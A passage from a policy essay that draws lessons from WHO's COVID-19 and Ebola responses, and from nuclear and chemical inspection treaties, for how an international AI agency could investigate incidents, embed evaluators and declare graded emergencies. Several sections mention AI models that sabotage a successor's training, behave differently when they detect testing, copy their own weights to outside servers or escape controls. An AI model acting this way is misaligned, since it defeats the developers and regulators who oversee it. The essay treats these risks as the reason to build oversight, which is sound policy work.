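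The news reached WHO by three routes on 31 December, all of which began with Wuhan's health commission. That morning a Chinese business site, Finance Sina, reported on one of the commission's notices to hospitals. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the story repeated elsewhere and emailed WHO to ask for more information. ProMED, an online outbreak bulletin, published a machine translation of the story, and a surveillance system that scans public sources flagged it to WHO's headquarters. In the afternoon WHO's Beijing office noticed the commission's public bulletin and told the regional office.

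None of these was a notification from China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) pointed out that China had claimed it notified WHO that day, then withdrew the claim for a time.

### Rule, habit or refusal

WHO lost the first two days because of the procedure it chose. Article 10 of the Regulations sets a 24-hour deadline for a first reply to a verification request, but the deadline doesn't apply to ordinary requests for information. WHO made an ordinary request on 1 January and asked for verification only on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed it the same day. The New Year holiday may explain part of the delay, but no rule required WHO to make the weaker request first.

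WHO spent another day waiting for China's reaction to its draft notice. The Regulations required WHO to consult China, but WHO went further and asked for China's concurrence, as was its habit. The delay did little harm in this case, but asking for concurrence could do serious harm in a faster-moving crisis or if a government took a week to reply.

The genome took much longer to publish. It came out nine days after the Wuhan institute sequenced it and two weeks after the Beijing submission to GenBank, a public database. GenBank had received that submission before WHO heard of the outbreak. In a routine quality check, its staff found the submission incomplete and asked for the missing details, but the scientist did not reply, so the sequence was not released.

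Deliberate control explains most of the rest. The Chinese magazine *Caixin* reported that on 3 January the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish results on the virus without permission. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist in Australia who worked with a team in Shanghai, put the virus's genome online. The authorities closed the Shanghai team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Other scientists urgently needed the sequence for tests and vaccines. By 13 January WHO had published a German laboratory's test protocol, and the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine.

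The reason officials took until 20 January to confirm that the virus was spreading between people is less clear. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 cases for most of a week from 11 January. Officials may have been hiding patients, but the early diagnostic criteria also required a link to the seafood market, so doctors who followed them would have missed many of the patients who caught the virus from someone else.

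WHO's experts reached Wuhan almost three weeks after the first reports. The delay stemmed from the International Health Regulations, which gave WHO no right to enter the country and so let China choose the date.

In a report released six weeks before a presidential election, the House committee's Republican staff called it "beyond doubt" that the Chinese Communist Party had engaged in a cover-up. There is strong evidence that the release of the genome was deliberately delayed. A cover-up is less convincing as an explanation for everything that went wrong, because WHO itself caused about three of the lost days.

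### What Articles 10 and 11 allow

Under Article 10, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify an unofficial report before WHO acts on it, and must offer to help assess the event. If the government declines the help, WHO may tell other member states what it knows if the risk is large enough to justify it. WHO must consider the government's views but does not have to follow them.

Article 11 covers the sharing of information more generally. WHO must send governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, whatever they need to respond to a risk. Information that a government has itself supplied through official notification gets extra protection. Unless that government agrees, WHO may not make it generally available to other member states until at least one of these conditions holds:

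- The Director-General has declared an international health emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

WHO judges whether a condition for sharing information has been met. If one has, WHO must consult the government about its plan to share the information, but it does not need the government's approval. Some governments believed that it did, and WHO's routine requests for their agreement did little to correct them. Drafters of an AI agency's rules can avoid this confusion by setting a deadline for the government's comments and stating that the agency may publish after the deadline.

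The extra protection gives a government some control over who hears about an event in exchange for reporting it early. This did not constrain WHO much in January 2020, because WHO had learned of the cluster from public sources and, after Thailand's case on 13 January, could argue that the disease was spreading internationally.

WHO's main difficulty was that it had too little information to share. Its officials complained in internal meetings in early January that China was giving them too little data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press, but WHO praised China's openness in public. It presumably feared that it would lose the little information it was getting if it criticized China, and it would have had the same fear even if the Regulations had let it publish anything it liked.

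### Immediate publication and short-notice access

The Independent Panel described "two worlds operating at very different speeds". In the faster one, software sifts news, gossip and scientific data as soon as people post them. In the slower one, officials pass information through confidentiality rules, verification requests and thresholds. The panel noted that a highly transmissible respiratory virus moves at the faster speed.

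WHO learned from open sources within a day that Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia, but it could not learn from them how many patients the hospitals had or whether nurses were falling ill, because those facts were in hospital files that no software could search.

The panel asked the World Health Assembly to let WHO publish information about potential pandemics immediately, without a government's prior approval. It also wanted WHO to have the power to investigate in any country, with access to sites at short notice, pathogen samples, and standing visas for international experts. On the evidence from Wuhan, the power to investigate would have helped more, because WHO already had considerable freedom to publish.

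Even that power might have achieved less than the panel hoped. The National Health Commission of China's *COVID chronicle outlining WHO mission published* (2021) described later visits by international experts looking for the origin of the virus as open, transparent and cooperative. It listed hospitals, the seafood market and disease control centres among the places they saw. Yet the experts did not get the patient records they needed, and when their findings came out in March 2021, WHO's Director-General said that they had struggled to get raw data.

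Governments had some good reasons for refusing such powers. A false or exaggerated alarm can ruin a country's trade and tourism. When plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, about 50 people died, but by common estimates the panic cost India close to $2 billion. Foreign experts in a laboratory may also see military or commercial secrets. Weaker states suspect that inspectors would visit them far more often than they would visit the United States or China.

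The best objection to immediate publication is that it could make governments less honest. Officials who expect WHO to publish whatever they tell it may tell it less, or order fewer tests. Confidentiality did not produce much candour in Wuhan, but that is only one case, and nobody can count the outbreaks that drew less attention in which it did.

Governments had to weigh these arguments when they negotiated amendments to the Regulations. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) set out governments' proposals beside an expert committee's technical recommendations. In January 2022 the United States had proposed dropping WHO's duty to consult a government before acting on unofficial reports. It also proposed giving governments 48 hours to accept an offer of help, after which WHO would have to share what it knew if the risk was great enough.

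The text that governments adopted in 2024 has no 48-hour deadline and no right of entry, so a government may still turn WHO's experts away. WHO must also still seek verification first. By the time the text took effect, the United States had rejected it as a threat to its sovereignty, although US proposals would have intruded much further.

The Pandemic Agreement went no further on access. An early draft would have had governments give WHO rapid access to outbreak areas, but governments removed that provision. The adopted treaty states that nothing in it gives WHO authority to direct a country's laws or policies, or to impose measures such as lockdowns. Governments left the sharing of pathogen samples and genetic data to an annex, which they still had to negotiate.

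### Inspection rights in nuclear and chemical treaties

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections in other fields. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to admit the IAEA's inspectors, who for years mainly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting.

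The IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare far more about its nuclear industry. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and take environmental samples. The state may shield sensitive equipment from view as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

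A government can still refuse access to inspectors who have such rights. In January 2020 the IAEA used the protocol, which Iran was then applying, to request access to two undeclared locations. Iran did not let the inspectors in until August and September, after the agency's governing board had called on it to cooperate. The inspectors still found traces of processed uranium, because uranium particles cling to soil and walls for years.

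In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The demand did not stop its weapons programme, but it made the agency's suspicions public and brought the dispute before the UN Security Council. A right of inspection can be useful even when a government defies it, because other governments can treat the refusal as a warning.

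The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The executive council of the organisation that enforces the treaty can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state can get as little as 12 hours' warning of the inspectors' arrival, but it may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter.

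No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one must make its accusation publicly, risks being accused in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out more than 200 routine inspections of chemical plants in a normal year without needing anyone to make an accusation.

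The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, and the record would not show it. Even so, an AI agency should not rely on governments to accuse each other. It would do better to visit every frontier developer regularly and give its own staff the right to request more visits.

### What an AI inspector would have to see

A nuclear inspector can collect evidence by swabbing a wall, but someone investigating whether an AI model tried to copy itself, or helped a user develop a weapon, would find almost nothing by walking around a data centre. The evidence is in computer files that the developer controls.

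Testing the model that customers use would not be enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) might sabotage the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use.

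Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in the answer. But its argument does not depend on trusting Apollo, because a test just before release cannot catch an escape that happened during training.

An inspector would therefore need:

- the version of the model involved, including versions that the company never released;
- the model's unedited written reasoning, where it produces any;
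- logs of its actions, and of who had access to its weights;
- alerts from the company's monitoring systems, and what staff did about them;
- private interviews with the engineers who noticed the problem.

A company can delete logs in seconds or routinely overwrite them, so a delay like Iran's seven months might leave no evidence to find in an AI case. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin as soon as the agency sends a request, before any dispute over access. The agency could also require developers to store tamper-evident copies of key logs with an independent custodian.

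Several parties could refuse access to a model. The developer may cite trade secrets or its customers' privacy, and its home government may cite national security, particularly if the armed forces use the model. If the model runs on rented servers in another country, the cloud provider and that country's government may also be able to refuse. Under an agreement that binds only the developer's home state, some of these parties could still refuse.

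### Evaluators inside the companies in autumn 2026

Some outsiders now have part of this access by invitation. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether a redaction matters without seeing what was redacted.

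In September, leaders of frontier companies went further and promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have such access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR had worked under similar limits before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages the company had cut from the public version.

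OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

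Two of the assessors have described their parts of the work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

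Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. That seems right, because an employee who notices something odd can follow it into another team's files, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first.

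Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. WHO's office in Beijing illustrates the first danger. Its staff were already in the country when the outbreak began, but they learned of it from a public bulletin, and being there only helped them see the bulletin sooner.

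Embedded evaluators solve the problem of short notice because they are already on site when something goes wrong. But they need the company's consent, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to renew the arrangement. An international agency could also embed evaluators, but on a legal basis that prevents developers from choosing or removing them. It could also adopt METR's redaction statement as a rule. A developer could ask the agency to cut a passage, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the cut affected the conclusions.

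### When a warning could spread the danger

In January 2020, the case for immediately publishing information about the new coronavirus was easy to make. Telling the world about a virus does not help it spread. Publishing its genome could in principle help somebody build it, but the virus was already spreading through air travel, and laboratories needed the sequence to make tests.

Warning others would be much harder for some AI incidents. Suppose a user finds a series of prompts that makes several leading models give detailed help with a biological weapon. A warning that included the prompts would make them available to everyone before the developers could block them. A report on stolen weights could help buyers find them, and a full account of how a model escaped its controls might help other people or models repeat the escape.

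Software security has a tested way of handling this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw. It then publishes the details without needing the maker's consent, whether or not the repair is ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

An AI agency could split its warnings in a similar way. It would immediately tell every government and frontier developer that an incident had happened, which systems it affected and how to protect them. It would give the dangerous technical details only to those who could repair the fault, and publish them later if that had become safe. Delaying publication would help less with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold. The agency might have to keep the details of those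 incidents secret indefinitely, while still telling the public that the danger exists.

Companies and governments would be tempted to claim that embarrassing facts are dangerous to publish. The agency should therefore hear their objections but decide for itself what to withhold, and each decision to withhold something should expire unless the agency's staff renew it in writing.

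## Declaring an emergency: who decides, when, and at what level of alarm

After WHO checks a report and warns other governments, its Director-General may have to decide whether the event is an international health emergency. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and another in May 2026. A declaration brings only non-binding recommendations, but it should get the attention of presidents and finance ministers who do not read outbreak bulletins.

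### How the Director-General reaches a decision

WHO's staff start with a risk assessment. They grade the danger to the affected country, to its region and to the world, on a scale that runs up to "very high". If the Director-General then thinks an emergency is under way, the Regulations set out these steps:

1. The Director-General consults the affected government about this preliminary view.
2. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency.
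3. The Director-General picks the committee from a roster of experts. It should include at least one expert nominated by the affected government.
4. The affected government may present its views to the committee, but it cannot ask for a postponement.
5. The Director-General decides, then tells all governments the decision, who sat on the committee and what they advised.

The affected government gets a hearing, but neither it nor the committee can veto a declaration. For years, Directors-General still convened the committee first and followed its advice. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has led WHO since 2017, went against the majority of the committee in July 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox although nine members opposed it and six supported it. In May 2026, he declared an Ebola emergency before the committee had met. He was the first Director-General to do so, as he told reporters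 three days later (WHO 2026).

The text had allowed this since 2005, though not very clearly. One paragraph of Article 12 lets the Director-General and the affected government agree that there is an emergency, leaving the committee to advise only on the recommendations. Another lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before deciding. A government that wanted to contest the declaration could have argued that he should have considered that advice first.

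### From 14 to 30 January 2020

On 14 January 2020, the day after Thailand confirmed its first case, a WHO scientist told reporters that there might be limited spread of the new coronavirus between people. The same day, WHO tweeted a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of such spread. Both statements were defensible, but anyone who saw only the tweet would have felt reassured.

Chinese experts confirmed the spread on 20 January, and the Emergency Committee met by teleconference two days later. Its members disagreed, and it advised against declaring an emergency. When the authorities announced the closure of Wuhan's transport links, Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day. According to WHO (2020), Chinese officials then reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. They also reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning that the virus had passed from person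 to person at least three times in a row. By a preliminary estimate, each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others.

The committee split again. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which the Regulations did not include.

Tedros followed the advice. He called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one, and the risk in China "very high", as Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported. He also called the regional and global risk high. But WHO's daily situation reports for 23 to 25 January gave the global risk as "moderate". WHO changed this to "high" on 26 January and said the earlier wording was a mistake. To anyone following the reports, WHO seemed to have raised its assessment, but it had only corrected an error in them.

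Tedros then travelled to Beijing, and the committee met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and the virus had spread between people in three other countries. The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, said at the briefing that this time its members "almost unanimously" favoured a declaration (transcribed in Rev, 2020). He mentioned the growing number of cases in China, the growing number of affected countries, and "questionable measures" that some governments had taken against travellers.

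That last reason is consistent with the Regulations, which are meant in part to prevent unnecessary interference with travel and trade. A declaration allowed WHO to issue formal advice against such interference. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) recommended no travel or trade restrictions. It also presented the declaration as a show of "support and appreciation for China". The committee again asked for an intermediate level of alarm, preferably one that would not require governments to renegotiate the Regulations.

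### The case for declaring a week earlier

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, though it acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight. The panel was right under the wording of the Regulations. The virus was new, travellers had already carried it to several countries, and nobody had a vaccine. The committee did not have to be sure that a pandemic was coming, because the definition refers to a "risk" to other states and a coordinated response that is "potentially" needed.

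WHO also had reasonable grounds to wait. On 23 January, it knew of no deaths or person-to-person spread outside China. The lockdown of Wuhan had just begun and might have worked. A visit to Beijing could produce better information, and a declaration could set off travel bans.

Most of these reasons concern whether a declaration would help, whereas the criteria concern the event itself. The committee on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had mixed the two in June 2019. The disease had just crossed into Uganda, but the committee still advised against a declaration, and its acting chair said there was nothing to gain from one and potentially a lot to lose. Tedros declared the emergency in July, after the committee's fourth meeting.

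Experts are right to consider the consequences of declaring an emergency, but when they present a worry about consequences as a finding that the criteria are not met, outsiders cannot tell whether they doubt the facts or fear the reaction. In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein analysed 101 committee statements and called for a standard interpretation of the criteria. They also found that the statements had become more detailed since COVID-19.

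### The price of a false alarm and the price of delay

Tedros reported nine cases outside China on 23 January and 98 on 30 January. That is about 3.4 doublings in seven days, or one roughly every two days. WHO's written statement put the 30 January figure at 83, and PAHO's *WHO declares Public Health Emergency on novel coronavirus* (2020) put it at 82. Using either figure changes the doubling time only slightly, to about 2.2 days.

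The number of known cases abroad rose elevenfold during the week's wait, partly because more laboratories could now test for the virus and more airports were looking for sick travellers. The epidemic itself probably about doubled in that time, since epidemiologists estimated at the time that infections in Wuhan were doubling every six or seven days.

Was the wait a mistake? Let *p* be the probability that an event will turn out to be serious. If the Director-General declares an emergency and the event fizzles out, the false alarm costs *C*. If he does not declare and the event is serious, the world suffers a loss *L* that a timely declaration would have prevented. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of not declaring is *p* × *L*. Declaring is the cheaper error when

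(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, which rearranges to ***p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)**.

Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs $20 billion in lost trade and travel and a timely alarm prevents $180 billion in losses. The Director-General should then declare an emergency if the probability that it is real is above 20/(20 + 180), or 10%.

*L* includes only the damage that the declaration prevents, which may be far less than the total. If most governments ignore the alarm, as many did in February 2020, *L* might be $10 billion, and the threshold would rise to 20/30, or 67%.

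The committee was also choosing between declaring on 23 January and waiting, since it had offered to meet again within about ten days, so *L* is only the loss caused by the delay. If a week's delay loses a third of the $180 billion, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%. Members who had just heard about fourth-generation cases and infected travellers could hardly have put the probability of a serious outbreak below that. Someone who put it at 50% could defend waiting only if they believed a false alarm would cost more than a week's delay. The dollar figures are invented, so they cannot prove the committee wrong, but a committee could usefully state its own estimates of *C*, *L* and *p*.

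The formula also treats the world as a single decision-maker, but the affected country bears most of the harm from a false alarm, while other countries get most of the benefit from a true one. A government that argues against a declaration at its hearing may be giving an honest account of the harm it would suffer.

### H1N1 in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

Critics have accused WHO of both errors. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza on 25 April 2009, the day her committee first met and about a week after the United States had reported its first two cases. On 11 June WHO moved to phase 6, the top of a separate pandemic scale. The phases tracked how widely the virus had spread but not how ill it made people, and most patients had a mild illness. Some governments had contracts committing them to buy vaccine once WHO reached phase 6, and they ended up with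 millions of unwanted doses.

In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. An investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that some of WHO's influenza advisers had taken fees from drug companies. WHO had kept the Emergency Committee members' names secret to shield them from pressure, which made the suspicion hard to answer.

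Fineberg's Review Committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy, the needlessly complex phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated the true number at around 280,000. The April declaration therefore looks justified. The phase scale and the contracts tied to it caused most of the problems.

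WHO waited far too long to declare Ebola an emergency. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and by the end of that month Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working there, was calling it unprecedented. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. Stocking's panel found the delay unjustifiable.

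Officials who remembered the attacks over H1N1 had good reason to hesitate in 2014. Critics can easily blame a false alarm on the person who raised it, but they struggle to show how many people died because an alarm came two months late. The incentives therefore favour delay, even though in these two cases delay probably did much more harm than haste.

### Precaution where it is cheap

The Independent Panel argued that WHO should start by assuming a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people, unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. In early January 2020, WHO advised governments on the balance of the evidence, so it described spread between people as possible. The panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume it was happening.

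The rule would have been right for SARS, H1N1 and COVID-19. It would have been wrong for the H7N9 bird flu that appeared in China in 2013, which infected people but did not spread widely among them, and largely wrong for the MERS coronavirus, which has mostly spread between people in hospitals. Two false alarms for three correct ones is a good record if the precaution is cheap, such as masks for hospital staff, but a poor one if it is closing airports.

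Under the threshold formula, the probability that justifies a measure depends on its cost and the losses it prevents. To use illustrative numbers again, protective equipment that costs $100 million and prevents $9.9 billion in losses is worth having at a probability of 1%. A border closure that costs $100 billion and prevents $100 billion in losses makes sense only above 50%. A single alarm applies one threshold to every measure, so officials hold back cheap precautions until they are confident enough to justify expensive ones.

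### Middle levels and the "pandemic emergency"

This is the best argument for a graded alarm, and reviewers have repeatedly made similar arguments. In 2015, Stocking's panel asked governments to consider an intermediate level. In 2016, the Review Committee on Ebola, chaired by Houssin, proposed an "International Public Health Alert". Four years later, Houssin chaired an Emergency Committee that badly needed such an alert. The Review Committee on COVID-19 suggested a formal notice for events that require urgent action but are not emergencies. It also wanted WHO to explain better what a declaration means and, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*, raised the possibility of a new acronym.

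Nannini and Burci (2024), in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, report that several governments, including the United States, proposed intermediate alerts during the negotiations on amending the Regulations. Governments rejected the idea and added a level at the top instead. Under the amended text, reproduced by the European Commission, an international health emergency is also a "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease causes it and all of these conditions hold:

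- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency through the same procedure as an ordinary emergency, and the declaration brings few additional powers under the Regulations. Its main use is probably that people will understand it. In February 2020 many people did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest formal alert, and they kept asking whether it would call the outbreak a pandemic. Tedros did so on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The word had no legal meaning in the Regulations,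 but it got far more attention than the emergency declaration had.

The new level would not have helped Houssin's committee on 22 January, because members who hesitated over the lower level would not have chosen a higher one.

A middle level has drawbacks too. A divided committee may choose it to avoid an argument, delaying the full alarm. Alert levels can also stay raised for years. The United States used a five-colour terrorism alert from 2002 to 2011 and never lowered the national level to either of the bottom two colours. WHO has had this problem even with a single level of alarm. Nannini and Burci note that the polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force in December 2023, when its committee voiced concern about how long it had lasted.

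WHO's Director-General can issue standing recommendations for a long-running risk without declaring an emergency, and first did so in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox. But a Review Committee must advise on them beforehand, so they suit the end of a crisis better than its beginning.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The first emergency WHO declared under the amended rules concerned Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, on the previous two days, both in travellers from the DRC.

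WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons for each part of the definition of an emergency. It counts uncertainty as a reason to act. Nobody knew how many people the virus had infected, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than the confirmed cases showed. In June 2019, when Ebola was in the same two countries, the committee had advised against a declaration. The definition had not changed, so the difference came from how people chose to read it.

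Tedros declared an emergency but decided that it was not a pandemic emergency. The committee met two days later and agreed on both points. The temporary recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) vary with the risk, which WHO rated very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and the region, and low elsewhere. WHO thus graded its advice under a single level of alarm, but only after declaring an emergency.

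The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. Uganda brought its outbreak under control and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 11,613 confirmed cases in the Congo by 17 November, 5,678 of them fatal. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, and fighting kept health workers out of parts of the area. Tedros kept the emergency in force on 18 November, and WHO updated its recommendations on 27 November. WHO does not appear to have declared a pandemic emergency for this or any other outbreak by early December 2026.

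### Separating the rating from the decision

The Emergency Committee both judges how dangerous an event is and advises on whether to sound an alarm that has political and economic effects. These two jobs are more separate in two other fields.

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale also covers near misses, since a failure of safety systems that releases no radiation can score up to 3. A rating does not trigger any action. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's government did not wait for a final rating before ordering everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It gave the order on the second day, when the provisional rating was only 4, and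 Japan's regulators raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April.

The slow rise from 4 to 7 also shows a weakness in having countries rate their own accidents. Their officials may be overwhelmed or have reasons to prefer a low number.

Famine experts use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which has five phases. An area is in famine, the worst phase, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least two people per 10,000 every day. Analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities assess the data, and an independent committee reviews any finding of famine. The analysts only classify the area, and the government or the UN decides whether to declare a famine.

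This arrangement lets experts publish a finding that a government dislikes. In August 2024 the review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan. Sudan's government rejected the finding and later withdrew its cooperation, but it could not have the finding removed. However, the thresholds include deaths that have already happened. By a common estimate, about half of the roughly 258,000 people who died in Somalia's crisis were already dead when the UN declared famine there in July 2011. The system also issues earlier warnings through its lower phases and projections, but donors had responded weakly to those.

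### Who would declare an AI emergency

An AI agency could copy the separation of rating from decision, provided that independent experts do the rating and do not wait for deaths to occur. It should not copy WHO's criterion of international spread, because customers in most countries can use a frontier model on the day of its release and nearly every serious fault would meet it. Better criteria would be how much harm the model could do, whether anyone can still contain it, and how fast the chance to contain it is disappearing.

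The agency would also need a graded alarm, with each level tied to particular measures. If a model might have copied its own weights to an outside server, the levels could look like this:

| Level | What the agency knows | What it asks for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A developer's logs suggest a copy, but nobody has confirmed it | Developers and cloud companies search their own logs | The expert on duty |
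| Alert | The developer confirms the copy but cannot find it | Cloud companies look for the model and cut it off; other developers suspend similar uses | The head of the agency |
| Emergency | Copies are running in several countries, or one is attacking computer systems | Governments coordinate shutdowns and protect hospitals, power grids and banks | The head of the agency, with expert review within 48 hours |

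A notice causes little disruption, so the duty expert could issue one at a probability of a few per cent. Declaring an emergency might interrupt services that millions of people use, so it needs stronger evidence. No level of alarm should automatically trigger purchases or shutdowns, because that would repeat the mistake of the H1N1 vaccine contracts and make the person in charge afraid to declare that level.

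The power to declare an emergency could plausibly go to a council of governments, an expert committee or a single official. A council would have the most authority, but it would be slow, and the country whose company was at fault would probably be a member. An expert committee would know more, but it could split, as Houssin's did, and many of its members would have ties to frontier developers. A single official can act within the hour and is easy to hold responsible. WHO's experience supports giving the power to an official, who should be free to declare first and consult the experts afterwards, as Tedros did in 2026.

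The power to declare an emergency is a lot for one person to hold, so it needs limits. An AI emergency could lapse after two weeks unless the head of the agency renewed it and published the reasons. The council could end an emergency early by a three-quarters vote, but the head would not need its approval to declare one. The affected governments and the developer should have a hearing, but in a fast-moving incident it would have to take a few hours rather than the 48 hours that the International Health Regulations allow. The agency should publish the experts' names, their financial interests and any dissenting opinions by the time the immediate danger has passed.

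The United States and China might still refuse to let an international official declare that one of their companies had caused an emergency. They would be more likely to agree if the declaration carried only advice, as declarations of health emergencies do.

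## Making sure that an alarm leads to action

Tedros's declaration of an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020 did not oblige any government to act. The Regulations require member states to maintain the capacity to respond to outbreaks, but do not require them to use it when the Director-General declares an emergency. The temporary recommendations that accompany a declaration are only advice. The Independent Panel observed that the rules focus more on what governments should avoid, such as interfering needlessly with travel, than on what they should do.

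National law could have required governments to act on an alarm from WHO. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024), the follow-up to the panel's report, cites a study of legislation in 48 countries, eight from each WHO region. Only eight of the 48 mention an international health emergency in their laws, while 38 mention an epidemic and 18 a pandemic. In most of these countries, a WHO declaration therefore had no automatic effect, although ministers may still have had emergency powers under laws that don't use WHO's term. Some negotiators of the 2024 amendments wanted to require governments to write the Regulations into national law, but the final text left this out.

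### February 2020

By the end of February, governments knew that the virus was spreading between people, that strict measures could slow it and that equipment would run short. On 30 January, the Emergency Committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated patients, traced their contacts and kept people apart. On 4 February, Tedros told governments that there were more than 20,000 cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries. Early that month, he also warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. A joint team of Chinese and international experts visited China from 16 to 24 February and concluded that the lockdown and other measures had quickly reduced transmission.

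Most countries did little with this knowledge. At first, many tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Most of the cases they found were therefore in travellers, which made it look as if the virus was not spreading locally. Italy discovered its first large outbreak on 21 February because an anaesthetist in Codogno bypassed the rules to test a patient who had not been to China.

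Reported cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic and the worldwide total was 118,000. The number outside China had doubled about every five days, though wider testing explains part of the rise. Many governments took concerted action only in March, and the panel called February "a lost month".

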